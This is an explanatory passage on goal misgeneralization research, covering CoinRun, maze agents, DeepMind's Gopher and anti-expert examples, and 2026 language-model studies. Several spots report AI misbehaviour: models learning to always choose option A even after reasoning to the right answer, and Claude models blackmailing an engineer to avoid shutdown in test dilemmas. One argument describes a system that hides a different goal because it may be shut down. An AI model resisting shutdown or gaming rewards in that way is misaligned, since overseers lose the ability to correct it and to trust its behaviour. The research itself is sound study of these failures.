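The 2021 claim about the critic relied heavily on a single episode. For the new version, the team took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and averaged the critic's estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This is much better evidence, though it does not rule out a small effect from the coin. It also avoids Hilton's worry about using the same levels to choose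 features and to measure their effect. The team also mapped which pixels most influenced the critic's estimate. The end wall appeared at least as influential as the coin, but from these maps alone the team concluded that the coin might still matter somewhat.

The team made the end wall passable to test whether the actor was trying to reach the wall, which the critic seemed to value, or just moving right. Ordinary levels can't separate the two because moving right always leads to the wall, where the episode ends. The agent reached the passable wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. In a typical episode the critic's value estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an actor pursuing what the critic valued would have stayed there or turned back.

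The two parts of the network had therefore learned different proxies for getting the coin. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" and attribute the split to different inductive biases. Both parts receive the same visual features from shared convolutional layers, but they have different tasks, which may explain much of the difference. The actor chooses a button, and in training "right" was usually a good choice. The critic predicts reward, and a nearby wall was a reliable sign that reward was coming.

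Getting the critic right may not prevent the failure, because even if the critic had learned the true value of every state, the actor might not pursue that value in new situations. The critic's estimates also don't reliably predict what the agent will do. An engineer who read the CoinRun critic's estimates would wrongly expect the agent to stop at the wall. The team showed this in one game with one training algorithm, so it is unclear how often actors and critics diverge.

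### Revised mazes

The team changed the objects in the color-or-shape maze. The agent now trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, and in testing it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It picked the gem 89% of the time (n=102), not counting cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek the line.

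Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in their follow-up that the line often vanished from the image the agent received, so 89% probably overstates how much the agent preferred color. In their smaller maze, an agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference. The 89% figure is not directly comparable with that 80%, because it comes from larger mazes and leaves out some accidental contacts.

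According to the ICML text, the behavior in each experiment was consistent across ten random seeds, while the arXiv version gives the number only as "multiple". Ten seeds would be too few to reveal rare exceptions. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

Krueger's maze experiment tested how an agent behaves when its proxy is imperfect during training. The team placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, widening the region from size 1 (just the corner) to size 16, and then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained on larger regions did better, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. Once the region is larger than a single square,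 an agent that goes straight to the corner will sometimes miss the cheese, so it can do better in training by looking for the cheese. But the upper right is still a good place to search first, and an agent can learn to use both location and the cheese itself. Mini and colleagues later found that the agent trained on a 5×5 region used both.

### Training against the proxy

The CoinRun and cheese results suggest that designers could fix the problem by varying the training levels until the proxy no longer predicts the reward, but they have to vary the right feature. Procgen already generates different layouts and obstacles for every level, which did not help as long as the coin stayed at the end. The designer has to think of moving the coin, and in a more complex task may not know which feature to vary. Langosco and colleagues also suggested methods, including one that Krueger had worked on,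 that look for patterns that hold across many different training environments, but they did not test them.

Later theory makes the risk more precise. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that when training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, it may produce an agent that competently pursues the different goal in new situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the threshold argument from the corner maze holds in general. When levels that separate the proxy from the goal are rare enough, a policy can score close to the best possible average in training and still pursue the proxy perfectly after deployment. Both results establish that a bad outcome is possible, but its likelihood depends on inductive bias, which neither result models.

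How much variety is enough also depends on the game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a third grid world in which the cheese usually sits on a dish, so an agent might learn to look for dishes instead. Ordinary training worked in this game once the cheese and the dish were apart in about 1% of levels, while the corner maze and keys and chests each needed roughly 10%.

Their regret-based alternative lets an adversary pick the training levels. They tried two versions. Prioritized level replay stores high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly, but it can only use levels that the original training distribution has produced. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the main experiments, the researchers chose edits that could not turn an ordinary level into one that separates the proxy from the goal. In a further test, they allowed edits that could, and ACCEL could then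 prevent goal misgeneralization even when the original distribution contained no levels that separate the two.

That partly solves the designer's problem, because nobody has to identify the proxy in advance. But the editing tool must still be able to make levels where the proxy and the intended goal differ, for instance by moving the cheese away from the corner, and the designer needs a simulator to train the agent on those levels. If no level available before deployment separates the two goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as letting the agent ask an expert for help.

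Some levels may be impossible, for example because a wall closes off the cheese. Every policy scores zero on them, so an adversary that picks the levels where the agent scores worst could keep choosing them, and the agent would learn nothing. An adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by picking these levels, because their regret is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed that training for the best worst-case score can misgeneralize when some levels have a low maximum score.

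Regret is hard to estimate, though, and bad estimates had undermined ACCEL in keys and chests. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels. They introduced an estimate that identifies such levels better and a level generator that gets more frequent feedback on its choices. Together, these consistently beat earlier methods, especially in larger environments. Mead and colleagues did not test for goal misgeneralization, so it is unknown whether the new estimate would fix ACCEL's problem in keys and chests.

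Another approach is to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Brown and Young extended their maze study to 298 agents, some of which trained with a second object that had no effect on reward. Their model describes what each agent values with ten numbers, one for each color or shape, and simulates how reward changes those numbers during training to predict which objects the agent will choose. The model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all the agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. When they fitted it only to agents trained on one goal, it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals in sequence. A version that left out the order of the two goals did nearly as well, so the model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

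A designer could use such forecasts to decide which proxies to separate from the goal during training, if the list includes the relevant features. There is a reason to do this early. In the same study, agents learned to value a new feature much less when the second goal shared a feature with the first. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings may learn little about rings, because going for red things already works.

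## DeepMind's parallel work and the shared name

Rohin Shah, who advised the camp team throughout its project, proposed the name "goal misgeneralization". Langosco and colleagues thank him for the name in their ICML paper and cite a DeepMind paper, then "forthcoming", as its source. That paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* by Shah, Varma and colleagues, came out in October 2022 and cites the ICML paper.

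The camp team demonstrated the failure in trained agents in 2021, more than a year before the DeepMind paper, which acknowledges those demonstrations. Shah supplied the name "goal misgeneralization". He contributed to both projects, so they were not independent discoveries. But DeepMind's experiments are separate evidence, because its researchers used other environments, other training methods and, in one case, no reward at all.

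### Why the name changed

The camp team had never been fully satisfied with its term. In their June 2021 companion post, Koch and Langosco wrote that they chose "objective robustness" partly because many readers would have taken "inner alignment" to mean the team had found a mesa-optimizer. They also argued that Hubinger's 2020 definitions did not clearly distinguish capability failures from objective failures.

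The difficulty was Hubinger's reliance on perfect inverse reinforcement learning. If the method assumes that the agent acts optimally, it will find an objective that every action serves, even mistakes, so no agent can be bad at pursuing its own objective. If it allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which actions are mistakes and which reflect an unusual preference.

Koch and Langosco contrasted this with an approach they had taken from Shah, which focuses on how a system generalizes and does not require identifying its true objective. The developer has to get good behavior in training and then make sure the system never does anything catastrophic elsewhere. Under this approach, competent and incompetent failures lie on a spectrum. Shah noted that his support for it was not independent evidence, since Koch and Langosco's post drew on his talks and his conversations with them.

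"Goal misgeneralization" suits Shah's approach because it describes a kind of bad generalization without assuming anything about an inner optimizer. Langosco and colleagues say they adopted it to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon. Several related terms already existed. Langosco and colleagues trace the discussion back to 2016, when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about "optimization daemons". Krueger had also co-written a 2018 paper that used "reward-result gap" for the difference between what a model was optimized for and what it appears to optimize.

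### A definition for any learning system

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralization that did not require reinforcement learning. Their definition starts from two versions of a model that do equally well in training but behave differently on new data, as in the maze with red doors.

In one of their examples, an assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that predict her past choices. She once chose a nonstop night flight costing 7 units over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, which give the three flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 also rank her choice first, with scores of 9, 1 and 3. The other training example is also consistent with both sets of weights. If the assistant learns the wrong set, it will act as though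 Alice likes expensive night flights, and in the test it books the worst flight available.

To say when a failure like this concerns goals, Shah and colleagues define two terms:

- A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning could mean writing a better prompt or training the model on a little more data.
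- A model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* if the model already does the corresponding task well, without any tuning.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the test setting, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal rather than the intended one. As in the camp team's 2021 definition, the model doesn't have to represent the goal internally. Shah and colleagues define capability in terms of quick tuning, but they call this definition provisional and don't specify how quick the tuning has to be.

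The ICML definition requires low reward and behavior that looks more like an agent's than a device's. It does not depend on whether the agent could have achieved the intended goal. Suppose a CoinRun agent that never encountered a lever in training plays a level where the coin is in a side chamber that opens only when the player pulls a lever. The agent runs competently past the chamber to the end of the level. Its reward is zero and, given a reasonable list of devices, its behavior looks goal-directed, so the ICML definition counts this as goal misgeneralization. Under DeepMind's definition, the classification depends on how much tuning the agent needs to get the coin. If it needs as much practice with levers as a new agent would, it was not capable of getting the coin, and this is a capability failure.

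DeepMind's answer seems more useful in this case, since making the agent care about coins would not be enough for it to get the coin. But reaching that answer requires a tuning experiment. Shah and colleagues used a looser standard for their own examples, requiring only that the model have clear capabilities that it "visibly retains" in the new setting.

### Following the wrong leader

Shah, Krakovna and colleagues took their main example from an earlier DeepMind project on learning from others. They note in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022) that they had not designed the agent to fail in this way.

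The agent moves through a simulated 3D world with obstacles and has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes randomly each episode. It gains reward for reaching the correct next sphere and loses reward for reaching a wrong one, and it can observe the rewards it has received. In training, it sometimes has a partner bot that visits the spheres in the correct order and may disappear partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the order and continue alone.

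For the test, the researchers replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it from one wrong sphere to another and kept collecting penalties. Over 100 runs, it scored far lower than a random policy, which usually earns 0 or 1. The intended behavior was to stop following after the first penalty and explore. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. They count this as a capability failure, and it is less harmful because a stuck agent does not keep visiting wrong spheres.

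During training, the partner was always right, so following it worked as well as knowing the order. The agent received no direct reward for following, but its network also had to predict the partner's relative position, which probably made following easier to learn. The agent's original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn to copy selectively.

### "What's 6?"

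The example without a reward used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues gave it a prompt describing a computer that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. The computer asks for the values of any unknown variables and gives the answer once it has them all. Ten sample dialogues followed, each with exactly two unknowns. The model's parameters did not change, so these samples served as its training data.

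The researchers then tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns, and measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or an answer. It generalized correctly to one and three unknowns, so it had not learned to always ask two questions. With no unknowns, it still asked a question. For 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied "6", it answered 8. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. That goal fits all ten samples but contradicts the instruction at the start of the prompt.

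They also built two small grid games. In one, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy them. After training in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, the agent kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes even after the monsters were gone. Training in 100-step episodes fixed this. In the other game, an agent that never stops learning earns reward for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. As it got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all of them. On an empty grid, the chance of a new tree was one in a million per step, so the agent earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set that chance to zero, the agent never recovered.

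Some of these results took more work than others. In the comments on *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a companion post to the DeepMind paper, one of the researchers recalled that the anti-expert needed no "coaxing" and that the Gopher idea worked immediately. The monster game took a lot of adjustment. At first the agent ran away, so the team made the monsters faster. Other ideas did not work. The team had guessed that a model that summarized news articles might learn the goal of stating facts, and would then invent some when summarizing essays that had none. It sometimes did, but its behavior was mostly strange, and the team could not attribute a clear goal to it. The published examples therefore show that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

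### Are these just capability failures?

One commenter on the post thought the examples were capability failures and saw no new reason to worry about deceptive or rebellious AI. The commenter argued that an agent that cannot learn after its environment changes will naturally fail, but that the tree-chopping agent could still learn and eventually succeeded. The commenter also attributed Gopher's question to faulty pattern-matching and found it awkward to say that a language model had goals at all.

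Under DeepMind's definition, an experiment could answer this by testing whether a little tuning produces the intended behavior. For Gopher, it almost certainly would, since Gopher worked out 6 + 2 without asking for the 2, and the user's reply gave it no new information. The anti-expert case is less clear. The agent could navigate, and Shah and colleagues say it would be "straightforward in principle" for it to realize from its rewards that it was going wrong, but that does not establish that it could quickly learn to do so. The commenter's objection is strongest for the tree-chopping agent, which needed much more training, though partly because it had no trees to practice on.

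Shah and colleagues make a separate argument for worrying about deception. They compare a system that does what its designers intend with one that has some other goal but knows that its designers may shut it down if it misbehaves. Both would behave identically in training, so even a perfect reward can't determine which one training produces. The small examples support the general point that correct feedback can fail to determine a system's goal, but they are not evidence that training will produce a deceptive system.

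### CoinRun again, and who was first

Shah and colleagues also repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that, unlike the camp team's, had memory. They got the same result across ten random seeds. The agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so they seem to have collected coins only by accident. In the ICML experiments, seeing the coin had made a small difference.

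A surprisingly small change to training fixed the problem. When the researchers placed the training coins 80, 90 or 100% of the way through the level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere, even though no training level had a coin in the first four-fifths.

DeepMind's list of earlier examples bears on the camp team's claim to be first. Langosco and colleagues claim "the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization" in the arXiv version of their ICML paper, and the "first explicit empirical demonstrations" in the proceedings abstract. But Shah and colleagues at DeepMind say that several older failures of image classifiers can be seen as goal misgeneralization. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and it labeled animals as wolves whenever there was snow. In 2018, other researchers reported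 a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to diagnose cancer when the picture contained a ruler, and a pneumonia detector whose predictions depended partly on which hospital had taken the X-ray.

If these count, the camp team was not first. But Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only for reinforcement learning, and they argue that skills and goals are hard to separate in a classifier. In their discussion, they make the narrower claim that they provided the first explicit examples in deep reinforcement learning systems. That claim holds because the DeepMind list has no earlier example from reinforcement learning.

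### Wrong goal or wrong reward?

In a game, anyone can look up what the reward would have been. This is harder when the reward comes from human judgments, as it did for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave detailed advice, such as switching bar codes.

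Shah and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT was trained mostly on innocent questions, learned to give informative answers, and kept doing so when the questions were harmful, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people who rated the answers to put helpfulness first. If they would have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, the training signal itself was wrong, and this was specification gaming. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the raters had probably disagreed about such answers.

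*More examples of goal misgeneralization* proposes asking how the raters would have reacted to a polite refusal. If they would have preferred it, the model misgeneralized. This test requires reconstructing judgments that the raters may never have made, which the DeepMind researchers expect to become harder as systems grow more complicated. In *AGI safety course workbook*, Shah and Krakovna use a similar case, InstructGPT's instructions for breaking into a neighbor's house, as a quiz question. Their table separates failures by whether the training data was incorrect and whether the system acts competently toward a goal, but students may also answer "it depends".

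A system can also fail in both ways. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that developers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may also generalize badly. Correcting the ratings would not necessarily fix such a system.

### Language models in 2026

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, avoided this ambiguity by making the reward correct for every training example. They turned 1,266 grade-school math problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train ten language models on them. The correct answer was always option A, much as the coin was always at the end of the level. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in a random position.

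Many of the smaller models had learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, chose it 99% of the time and got about 26% of the questions right, roughly the rate expected from guessing. After training on the same problems with shuffled answers, it got about 67% right. Larger Qwen models mostly did not learn the shortcut, but Llama 3.1-8B did, so size alone does not explain the difference.

The models often worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, another language model judged that the reasoning supported the correct answer but the final choice was wrong in about 66% of cases. Simply comparing the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer gave 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but after training with shuffled answers the two figures were only 6% and 0%. This is unusually direct evidence for the condition that DeepMind added to the definition, because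 the models' own output contained the solutions, so nobody had to tune the models to find out whether they could solve the problems.

The preference for A also carried over to other subjects, such as biology and logic. On 50 questions from these subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training with shuffled answers. Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for another 200 steps with shuffled answers. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects. Fifty questions are too few for precise estimates, but the result suggests that a developer could correct the problem on the original task and miss it elsewhere.

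Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced a starker failure in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first trained a model to imitate two characters, each of which answered questions under one label and refused them under another. Reinforcement learning under one label then reduced accuracy on the same questions under the other label from 40% to zero. Because the researchers had deliberately trained the refusals into the model, the result shows only that such a failure is possible.

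*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats both goal misgeneralization and emergent misalignment as unintended generalization. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more broadly. The two differ because the narrow training data often contains harmful advice or reward hacking, whereas goal misgeneralization can happen when all the feedback is correct.

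*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how well safety training carries over in commercial models. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was that safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat and did not cover situations where the model could use tools. In those situations, the model seems to have fallen back on expectations from its initial training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. If so, the cause differs from the one in CoinRun, where the agent learned the wrong goal from the rewarded task.

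They first trained a Claude model on about 10,000 examples that were similar to the test and had the model avoiding the harmful option. The average rate of misbehavior across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Adding explanations of the model's ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehavior in separate, broader audits. In CoinRun, adding levels like the test was enough because the researchers only needed the agent to collect coins in that game. The blackmail test was meant to represent many other situations, most of which nobody had written down.

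Another dataset, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave carefully reasoned advice, worked better. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did best in the broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues believe that teaching the reasons for good behavior helps it carry over to new situations, although they don't fully understand why their methods work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like cases, had a blackmail rate near zero in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases.
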